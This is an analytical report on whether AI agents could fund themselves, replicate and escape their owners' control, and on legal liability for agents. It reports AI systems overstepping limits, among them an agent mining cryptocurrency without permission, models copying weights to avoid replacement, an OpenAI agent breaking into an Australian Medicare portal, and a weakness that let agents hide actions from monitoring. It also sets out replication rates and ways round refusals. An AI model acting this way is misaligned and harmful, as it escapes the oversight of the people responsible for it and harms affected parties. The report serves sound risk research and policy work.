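The index also leaves out the parts of freelancing that involve dealing with people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and the test didn't include finding a client, agreeing a price or chasing a late payment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about three such tests, including this one. They expect systems with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job.

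Mazeika and colleagues' "autoflation" measure does account for cost. It is the percentage by which AI would reduce the total price of all the projects if a buyer used the cheapest acceptable method for each. However, it excludes the cost of failed attempts. Suppose an agent spends $20 on each of ten $100 jobs and completes one. A buyer could get that job for $20 instead of $100, so the price of the whole set falls by 8%. But the agent has spent $200 to earn $100. AI can therefore make work cheaper for buyers well before an agent could support itself by doing the work.

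Competition could also keep a self-funding agent's profits low. Any agent that can do a $100 job for $10 probably runs on a model that thousands of other people can use. They will offer the same service, and the price will fall towards $10. Qu and colleagues predict that this kind of competition will push down human freelancers' pay, but it would reduce an agent's income as well.

### AI agents in charge of shops

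Running a business tests an agent for months rather than for one project, and it exposes the agent to customers who may be dishonest. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, set prices and managed the stock. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

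Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business grew to four vending machines in three cities. The most useful changes were routine ones. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds.

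People did much of the work behind these results. They stocked the shelves and delivered the goods, and because Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, a human had to check every purchase. Employees also stepped in when Claudius made bad plans. It was ready to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, and it offered someone a job as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic doesn't say whether the profit figures deduct the cost of running the models or of the staff's time. In one message, the AI chief executive reported revenue of only $2,649.20 for the quarter so far, so a few hours of paid help each week could have wiped out the profit.

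The agent's customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who had grown tired of demanding discounts by the time its results improved. But when reporters at the Wall Street Journal had their own machine, they persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs went further in April 2026 and opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, managed by an agent named Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, made nearly all the decisions about design, stock and hiring. Luna had $100,000 to spend and instructions to make a profit.

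The shop had lost $62,000 after about four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $30,000 over that time. If the loss includes rent, the shop would have lost $32,000 even without it. At the same rate, the remaining $38,000 of its $100,000 would last about two and a half months. Slashdot relays that a reporter who visited in September found no customers.

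Luna also needed people to do things that a human shopkeeper would do herself. Its founders signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, and later approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced it to close. One employee told the Times that she had to "boss the boss". *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the lateness policy, which it had written and forgotten.

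Memory of this kind may be a bigger obstacle to self-funding than the difficulty of any one task. Qu and colleagues think small errors build up over long periods of work. In the Remote Labor Index, however, success rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer. But an agent can start each of those projects afresh, while an agent running a shop has to remember decisions it made months earlier.

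Andon Market is still a harsh test, because many human-run boutiques also lose money in their first months, and nobody gave a human manager the same budget and premises for comparison. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders wanted to find out what the agent could and couldn't handle, rather than make a profit from retail. They plan to keep the shop open for the full three-year lease, which will cost $270,000 in rent alone. Unless sales rise greatly, Andon Labs will have to pay that rent.

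Andon Labs also opened a Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how it was doing after two weeks. That is too soon to tell whether a café can cover its costs, especially when customers may come to see the AI manager rather than for the coffee.

### Wallets and payment systems

Even a profitable agent would need somewhere to keep its profits. Banks open accounts for identified people and companies, and an AI agent is neither. Luna's debit card drew on an account that Andon Labs had funded and could close.

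Spending money from a cryptocurrency wallet requires a secret number called the private key. The network accepts any payment with a valid signature made with that key, without checking who or what signed it. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a wallet through the network's own rules. So an agent that holds a key can hold and spend money in practice, even though the law doesn't let it own any.

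An agent can already buy some of what it needs this way. OpenRouter, which gives access to many language models, accepts cryptocurrency, and so do some cloud companies. Developers are also building payment systems specifically for software. One is x402, which lets a website charge a program that requests a page or a service. Another is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. Qu and colleagues present both as examples of how machines could pay without human involvement. But AP2 is a weak example of independence. It makes it easier for an agent to work unsupervised, but it still relies on a user's signed authorisation to show that the agent may spend her money.

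A private key also protects an agent's money only if nobody else has a copy. Whoever creates the wallet can keep the key, and whoever runs the agent's computer can usually read it. Special hardware can hide a program's memory from the computer's operator, but someone has to choose to use it. Otherwise, the people who set up or run the agent may be able to spend the money in its "own" wallet.

Cryptocurrency wallets add a further risk for an agent that people can easily manipulate, because payments from them are normally final, whereas a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment. An agent that reporters could persuade to give away its entire stock might also send its savings to a stranger.

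An agent with cryptocurrency still needs to find customers, and it needs companies willing to sell to it. OpenRouter and the cloud companies can refuse a customer or obey a court order, and model developers can withdraw their models. Many payments use stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the dollar, and the issuers of the main ones can freeze them. Many freelance sites ask workers to prove their identity, so an agent would probably need a person to let it use their name.

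Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could spread its business over several providers and countries, so central control would make self-sovereign agents rarer but not impossible. They are probably right that no single provider's refusal would be enough to stop such an agent. But an agent that has to avoid the biggest platforms loses the best-paid work and the cheapest suppliers, and on present evidence it has little profit to spare. Whether it could keep running on hardware that no supplier controls is a separate problem, which involves its ability to copy itself as well as money.

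### Truth Terminal, and money an agent did not earn

The best-known example of a rich AI agent is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, created the bot, set up its accounts and kept access to them, so he could have stopped it from posting or spending. Qu and colleagues count it among the partial forms of self-sovereign agent that developers have already built. They describe it as an autonomous chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, which makes it sound more independent than it was.

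The bot Truth Terminal got its money from gifts and a cryptocurrency's rise in price rather than from selling anything useful. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year someone else launched a meme coin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke) inspired by the bot's posts. People sent some of the coins to the bot's wallet, the bot promoted the coin, and the price rose until its holdings were worth more than $1 million on paper, though selling them all would have pushed the price down. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this type depend on a single source of income, usually meme coins, and that a change in one platform's rules could end that income.

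Still, the break-even condition compares income with costs over a period, so it leaves out savings such as this gift. At $168 a week, $50,000 would pay for more than five and a half years of operation. The real costs would be higher, and the price of bitcoin could fall. But an agent that alone controlled a sum like this would not have to earn anything for a long time, and its donor couldn't take the money back. Ayrey's access to the accounts was therefore the restraint that mattered for Truth Terminal. A rich admirer who wanted to free an agent from its owner could do so more easily by giving it money and sole control of the key than by waiting for it to run a business profitably.

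An agent could also make somebody else pay its costs. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that one of their agents had used computing power to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Mining is usually unprofitable for anyone who rents the machines, but it costs the agent nothing if its owner pays for them. The owner could still switch the machines off once someone noticed, so the agent hadn't become self-funding.

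An agent might earn more from crime than from mining. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent told to maximise revenue could drift into spam or fraud because they pay better than honest work. Training in norms should make this less likely, though they don't expect it to eliminate the risk. Trials of honest work so far may therefore understate what an agent could earn. A phishing agent doesn't have to satisfy a reasonable client, and if it sends a million emails, a success rate far below 2.5% may be enough.

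## Whether an AI system could keep running without its owner

Even a rich AI agent runs on a computer that somebody can switch off. Its best protection would be to have copies running elsewhere, so that switching off one computer wouldn't stop them all. Whether it could keep running without its owner would then depend on how fast new copies appear and how fast people remove old ones.

The script that runs an AI agent is small and easy to copy, but if it calls a commercial model over the internet, every copy stops working once the vendor refuses its requests. An independent copy also needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training, and a computer powerful enough to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, but Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, so anyone can download and run them, and Alibaba has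 no practical way to recall them.

### When copies appear faster than people remove them

Qu and colleagues give a condition for a self-sovereign agent to persist: it must make copies faster than people take them down. A birth-and-death process, a model that biologists use for small populations, shows what this means in numbers. Suppose that each copy makes b new copies a day on average, that people remove copies at a rate of d per copy per day, and that each of these events happens independently of the others. Starting from N₀ copies, the expected number after t days is:

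N₀ × e^((b − d) × t)

If an agent starts with 100 copies, and b is 0.10 and d is 0.15, the expected number of copies after 30 days is about 22. If the two rates are swapped, it is about 448. A fairly small difference in how quickly people find the copies can therefore determine whether the agent spreads or disappears.

An agent in decline could still be running three months later, though, because at the first pair of rates the expected number takes about 92 days to fall to one.

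Nor do favourable rates guarantee survival for an agent that starts with a single copy. When b is 0.15 and d is 0.10, the next thing to happen to any copy is a birth with probability 0.15/0.25, or 0.6, and a removal with probability 0.4. Let q be the probability that the whole line descended from one copy eventually dies out. This happens if people remove the copy before it reproduces, or if it reproduces first and the lines from both resulting copies die out:

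q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solution that applies here is q = 0.10/0.15, or about two thirds. Most lines would die out early through bad luck, even though copies are made faster than they are lost. An agent with ten copies disappears only if all ten lines die out, which has a probability of (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. So it would be much easier to stop an escaped agent while it had one or two copies than after it had ten.

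### One ban can remove every copy

In the model, people remove copies one at a time, but in practice they often remove many at once. If a cloud company traces one copy to a stolen payment card, it can look for other accounts that use the same card or hold the same files and close them all together.

Suppose all the copies rent machines from one provider, which discovers and bans them all once every 60 days on average. This raises the daily removal rate by only about 0.017, to 0.117, still well below the birth rate of 0.15. By the simple condition, the agent should persist. But the chance of getting through a whole year without a ban is only about 0.2%. The expected number of copies would still grow, because there would be an enormous number of them in the rare cases where no ban came, so it is a poor guide to what would probably happen.

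An agent could spread its copies over several providers, which would help if the providers acted independently. But they might not, because security teams share information about attacks and one court order can cover several companies. The copies would also have a lot in common, such as the same model and habits, so a method for finding one would probably find others.

New copies can also come in groups. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), describes a flaw OpenAI found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let an attacker run code on affected systems. An agent that found such a flaw first might spread to many machines in a few days, until owners installed an update that stopped it from getting into more.

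### Testing the separate steps

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that test the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself. The tasks cover getting resources, getting a model's weights, setting up a copy on another computer, and staying there for a long time. The five models in the first round did not pose a credible threat. They could rent a cloud computer, but they had trouble with the identity checks that financial companies require and with setting up copies that would last.

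Scores then rose quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top scores were 84% for obtaining computing power, 80% for obtaining weights, 46% for copying onto a new computer and 70% for staying there.

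An agent has to do all of these things in sequence. If one model had all four top scores, and success at one step did not affect its chance of success at the next, it would complete the sequence about 22% of the time. The real rate may be lower, because the tasks were simplified and a real agent would also have to avoid detection. AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

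According to the AI Security Institute, a model that can't do the component tasks in these tests probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can do all of them might still fail to carry out the whole process.

Long-term survival may also require skills that short tasks don't measure well. *SOCK* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models can make copies of themselves that persist on different kinds of computer systems. It reports that models had serious difficulty retaining context. The shop-managing agent Luna had much the same problem when it forgot its own lateness policy.

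### Testing the whole sequence

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, has since tested the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and run the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table gives the results for the first server, with and without the runs in which the model refused the task.

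| Model in charge | Model it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
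| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. The 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how well it can install somebody else's model on a server it has broken into. To replicate, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer, which the experiment did not test. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and the smaller one needs only one graphics processor (GPU), which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

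The relevant success rate depends on who wants the copies. If someone orders a model to spread, the model may refuse, so the last column is more relevant, though Air and colleagues found that rewording the request often got past refusals. If an agent spread on its own initiative, there would be no request for it to refuse.

Air and colleagues also showed that a copy could make further copies. In a single demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In a larger set of trials with Qwen3.5-122B, excluding refusals, copies succeeded against the next server 9% of the time, and copies of those copies succeeded 6% of the time.

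At a success rate of 9%, a copy would need about 11 attempts on average to produce another copy. A successful replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, so 11 attempts might take less than half a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. On timing alone, new copies could easily be made faster than existing ones are removed.

Finding 11 suitable servers would be harder. Air and colleagues told the agent where each target was, and each had one easy weakness and no defences such as intrusion detection. Each target also had GPUs with enough memory to run the model, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think finding servers that are both powerful enough and easy to break into is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Such servers may become easier to find as capable models get smaller and more companies install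 GPUs.

Hardly any of these tests include people who are trying to remove the copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a scenario in which the agent works under persistent threats of termination. But a test would have to include a competent defender to estimate d.

### Whether a model would try

A model that can replicate won't necessarily try to. In December 2025 AISI reported no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues measured only ability, but they cite studies in which models did try under particular conditions. In one, more than half of the models tried when researchers gave them control of a group of computers and put them under operational pressure. In another, some models tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that their developer planned to replace them.

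These studies provide some support for Omohundro's prediction that a system with a goal will try to stay in operation. But researchers set up the situations in which the models tried to do so, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. An agent could also replicate itself without having goals of its own. A criminal could tell an open-weight model to spread, and its copies might keep running long after the police arrested her.

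*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of the abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative", its lowest grade, because the two studies it assessed on the topic had conflicting results. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication. The review appeared in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to the middle of 2025, so it excludes Opus 4.6 and the Qwen models that copied themselves.

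They also found that none of the 19 studies was a highly valid guide to behavior outside the laboratory. Researchers may never be able to responsibly test the most dangerous abilities much more realistically, because the most realistic test of replication would be to release an agent on the internet and see whether anyone could remove it.

### A fleet of servers that paid its own rent in a simulation

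An agent can rent computers instead of breaking into them. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a network of servers that share freely licensed videos and manage their own money. Every twelve hours, a program on each server decides whether to renew the server's lease or to rent, set up and fund a new server. A server nearly out of money sends the rest to the richest server it can find. The program follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model, so it tests the economics of copying separately from the agent's intelligence.

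Dogariu and Pouwelse ran their real code in a simulation, with a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of the marketplace where the servers would rent machines. In one run, the first server received €10,000 and the network earned nothing. The network grew to 33 servers within 25 days, which protected it against the removal of any one server. But more servers also used up the money faster, and the last one expired on day 153. The same money could have rented a single server for about 3,060 days, or more than eight years, but shutting down that server would have ended the whole project.

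In the other run, the servers had an income. The network lasted 510 days, mostly with 40 to 80 servers. Over that time, 268 new servers started and 190 stopped. The network didn't depend on any particular server, because any server with enough money could start another.

This second run shows that the copying mechanism works, but not that such a network could survive in the real world. There were no real customers, and Dogariu and Pouwelse set the income at ten times the rent, partly because about half the payments failed to arrive in the simulation. To cover its rent, the network would have to charge about ten times the commercial price of storage, so it would need people who badly wanted material that ordinary companies refused to host.

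The simulation also had no one trying to take the servers down; they shut down because they ran out of money. In the later part of the run, while income was coming in, each server produced only about 0.02 to 0.03 new ones a day, depending on how cautious its settings were. A takedown rate of 0.05 a day, half the lower removal rate in the worked example, would have shrunk the network.

Several kinds of failure could affect every server at once. The servers all rent from one marketplace, SporeStack, and cannot switch to another. They also check a shared code repository every minute and install any changes, so anyone who controlled the repository could stop the whole network with one edit. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to replace this update process with voting. The simulation ran on a single workstation, and the longer run ended when that machine crashed.

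### Rogue replication and rogue deployments

In 2024, METR set out a "rogue replication" threat model, which Air and colleagues describe as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. At the time, this was mostly reasoning about future systems, since no AI model could complete every step.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally listed it as an ability that would require stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model. Both companies made these changes while scores on replication tests were rising.

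METR has shifted its attention to the computers inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the company's efforts to find and stop it. It expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially in the following months.

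This judgement is more cautious than AISI's, but it concerns a different situation. An agent hiding in its developer's data centre already has everything it needs, so it doesn't have to earn money, rent machines or steal weights over the internet. But because the copies are all in that data centre, the developer can cut them off at once if it discovers them.

The evidence behind METR's judgement is unusually good, since the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR acknowledges that the arrangement also had weaknesses. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

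### Surviving without a human economy

A copy of an AI system that runs for months on rented machines depends on people the whole time, though they need not know about it. The technician who replaces a failed drive in a data centre does not know which customer's program was using it, and the power company bills only the data centre. An agent could therefore escape its owner and everyone else who wanted to direct it, while thousands of strangers unknowingly kept it running by doing their jobs.

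To keep running without any human economy, an AI system would have to replace all the people whose work it depends on. Electricity would probably be the most urgent problem. A data centre's backup generators stop when their tanks run dry, and the grid needs fuel, spare parts and crews to repair the lines after a storm. Solar panels would remove the need for fuel deliveries, but the panels, batteries and the equipment that connects them also wear out.

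The computers would last longer, but not indefinitely. The copying condition applies to hardware too, because new machines have to be made faster than old ones fail. If a tenth of an AI system's processors failed each year and nobody made any more, about 59% would be left after five years and 35% after ten. The system could keep copying its software, but it would have fewer and fewer processors to run it on.

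Making new processors is probably the hardest part. A modern chip plant needs extremely pure chemicals, a steady supply of electricity and water, and machines that only a few companies can build. The most advanced plants depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and ASML buys parts from many suppliers. Somebody also has to mine the raw materials, carry everything between these places by ship, lorry and aircraft, and maintain those vehicles.

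Robots could in principle do this work, but they would have to do nearly all of it. If the whole chain involved 1,000 jobs and robots could do 99% of them, people would still have to do the other ten. If one of those ten was repairing the robots' own motors, the rest of the chain would gradually stop. Stockpiles of spare parts would delay this, perhaps by years, but they would eventually run out. How soon an AI system could manage without people therefore depends on the last few jobs, which are likely to be the hardest to automate. A forecast that robots will soon do most factory work doesn't tell us when they could do those jobs.

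The replication tests provide no evidence about any of this, including whether an agent could make a chip, because the researchers supplied working computers at the start of every test.

An AI system's physical dependence on the human economy gives some protection against the worst outcomes in the classic risk argument. A system that planned ahead would have a strong reason not to destroy the economy that made its replacement parts. But it would have no similar reason to obey its owner, since the economy would carry on without her. It could also pay people to build the robots and factories that would later replace them, and each of those people might think they were filling a routine customer order.

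### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 is the best recent evidence that an owner can still stop its most advanced systems. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked.

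OpenAI had also halted or cut back work in July and August, and there is no sign that its models could prevent either. That counts against any claim that the most advanced systems were already beyond their owners' control.

However, an owner can stop only what it knows about. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

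The pauses also depended on OpenAI owning or renting the machines and keeping the weights to itself. Alibaba could halt all its own training without affecting copies of Qwen on other people's computers. Whoever runs the machine, the company that supplies it or, ultimately, the company that supplies the power can switch off a copy of an open-weight model, but each would first have to find out that the copy was there.

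## Who answers for an AI agent in law

A court cannot usefully fine an AI agent or send it to prison, so when one causes harm, the victim has to find a person or company to hold responsible. The law offers several ways to do this, which work reasonably well when a known company built and ran the agent, but badly when nobody can find out who ran it, or when that person is dead, abroad or penniless.

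### How the law reaches people through an agent

Suppose the freight company's coding agent makes a mistake in the invoicing system that sends one customer's confidential rates to a competitor. The customer loses a large contract and sues the freight company, and perhaps the vendor too.

Agency law could make the freight company liable for what the agent did on the job. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer had forbidden the conduct. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can treat AI agents in much the same way.

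What the job included may be hard to say, though. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user hasn't said which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent or whether it may delegate work to other agents. Kolt also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling a human agent, will work well on systems that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret.

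Product liability applies to the maker of a defective product. In the United States, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so product liability mostly didn't apply to it, but this has begun to change. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death case about a 14-year-old's use of a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed, partly on the basis of the product's design. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court has not decided whether those claims are right. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Product liability would not help the freight company's customer much, because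 it mostly covers injuries and damaged property, not lost business.

Negligence would probably be the customer's best claim. The customer would have to show that the freight company or the vendor failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. Letting an agent change live billing records without a test run might be enough. But proof is difficult if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled a system and can't explain its behaviour.

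Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. Courts apply this rule to only a few activities, and running an AI agent isn't generally one of them. Lee and colleagues point out that California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously does not create strict liability either.

Enterprise liability applies a similar idea to a whole business, so that a firm that profits from an activity also pays for the accidents the activity regularly causes. Gervais and Nay suggest it, along with compulsory insurance and pooled compensation funds, for AI systems so opaque that victims could rarely prove a particular mistake.

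A company is unlikely to escape legal responsibility by blaming its AI agent. When Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

### Intent without a mind

Legal rules that depend on what somebody intended are harder to apply to an AI agent. Fraud and most serious crimes require intent of some kind, and a contract requires the parties to agree. If an agent lies to a customer and no human wanted it to, it isn't obvious that anyone has committed fraud.

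Gervais and Nay reply that courts have never needed to look inside anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case, a man claimed he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. American courts have convicted companies of crimes since at least 1909 by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's. When a program makes a contract without human review, the owner's decision to use the program legally counts as the necessary intent.

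Gervais and Nay separate status, which is whether something is a legal person with its own rights and standing, from attribution, which is whose intent and responsibility a court should find behind an act. A court can attribute an AI agent's conduct to a company without giving the agent any status. They treat governance, which includes insurance and regulation, as a further matter that lawmakers can settle without deciding whether an AI system has a mind.

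To decide when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional, they propose looking at five factors:

- how far the agent went beyond its instructions on its own initiative
- how persistently it pursued its goal
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- whether anyone can explain what it did
- how sensitive the setting was, as with children or medicine

Researchers tested an agent's persistence by telling it to build a small web server with a login system, then sabotaging its work with missing software, wrong file permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and rarely just repeated a failed command. Courts often infer from this kind of behaviour that a person acted on purpose.

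The experiment is less helpful for deciding whose purpose the agent was pursuing. A persistent agent may be pursuing something its owner would have forbidden. That matters little if the owner only has to pay for the damage, but much more if she could go to prison. Gervais and Nay accept this, and would rather prosecute people for recklessly deploying a dangerous system than treat the system's apparent intentions as theirs.

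One might also object that attributing intent to an AI agent amounts to making it a legal person. Proponents of attribution answer that a court can attribute intent for one purpose, such as a claim for damages, without doing so for any other, and that the agent gains no right to own property or sue. More importantly, a human or a company still has to pay. When a US appeals court considered a claim about videos that TikTok's algorithm had recommended, it treated the recommendations as TikTok's own expression. This seems right, but attribution doesn't help a victim who can't find a person or company to hold responsible.

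### The Medicare breach

In 2026, an AI agent hacked an Australian government web portal. It was clear who was responsible as soon as the government heard about the hack, but it didn't hear for twelve weeks. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked an agent to research public medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read parts of some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor".

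| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal (19 June in Australia) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for reports of security flaws |
| 11 September | Government staff notice the email |
| 24 September | Australia announces the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

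OpenAI found the breach while searching its records after the attack on Hugging Face, then waited another four weeks to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff chose the inbox they emailed because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

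Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Australia could hold the company to account only because it had kept records, searched them and admitted the breach. Anthropic's disclosed breaches came to light in much the same way. An operator that kept no logs, or chose to say nothing, would probably not have been held to account.

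So far OpenAI has answered to politicians rather than a court. Kwon apologised at the hearing, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to attend. In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. Hacking offences usually require someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI says its models took actions the company did not intend. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Gervais and Nay would count that as persistence, but a court would still have to decide whether it was evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

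Political pressure seems to have had some effect. OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations immediately, even before it fully understands what happened, and it told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. It also says it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering.

### Why the law has always wanted a human

OpenAI both built and ran the Medicare agent, which is the simplest arrangement for a victim. Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, compares it with two others in a 2026 paper that Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* summarises. In the first, one known firm develops the agent and another deploys it, as with the freight company and its vendor. In the second, nobody can identify a developer or a deployer.

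Rajagopalan tests each arrangement against agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. She finds that all five fail when no developer or deployer can be identified. Agency law requires a principal, product liability requires a maker, and negligence requires someone who was careless. Strict liability does not require fault, but it still requires a defendant. Tougher laws for AI companies would not help a victim who doesn't know which company to sue.

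She also argues that non-human legal persons, which have existed for two thousand years, have always relied on people to act for them. The Romans let associations own property, but human officers acted for them. In India, a Hindu idol can own a temple's land, and a human manager looks after the land and goes to court for the idol. A waqf, an Islamic charitable endowment, has a trustee. When New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, it created an office for two people to speak for the river. A court can find these people, question them, prosecute them and have them replaced. AI agents, by contrast, can act in the world without any legal status, and sometimes without a human in the responsible role.

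The law may deter a human wrongdoer even when his victims can't identify him. Most people who lose money to an online fraudster never learn his name, but he may commit fewer frauds if he thinks the police are getting better at catching people like him. If an agent keeps running after its owner has died, however, the threat of a lawsuit deters nobody. Rajagopalan proposes to ensure, mainly through registration, that there is always a human to find.

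### How an agent becomes untethered

Cowen and Pearson describe several ways in which an agent could become untethered:

- Someone releases it on purpose. Platforms already let people create agents that keep no activity logs, have no off switch, hold cryptocurrency and copy themselves when anyone tries to stop them.
- The owner vanishes. A person or company might mean to monitor an agent but die or disappear first.
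- The owner is in a country, such as North Korea, where foreign courts can't reach her.
- The owner is a shell company that victims can identify but that has no money to pay them.
- One agent creates another, which creates another, until nobody can connect the last one's acts to the person who started the chain.

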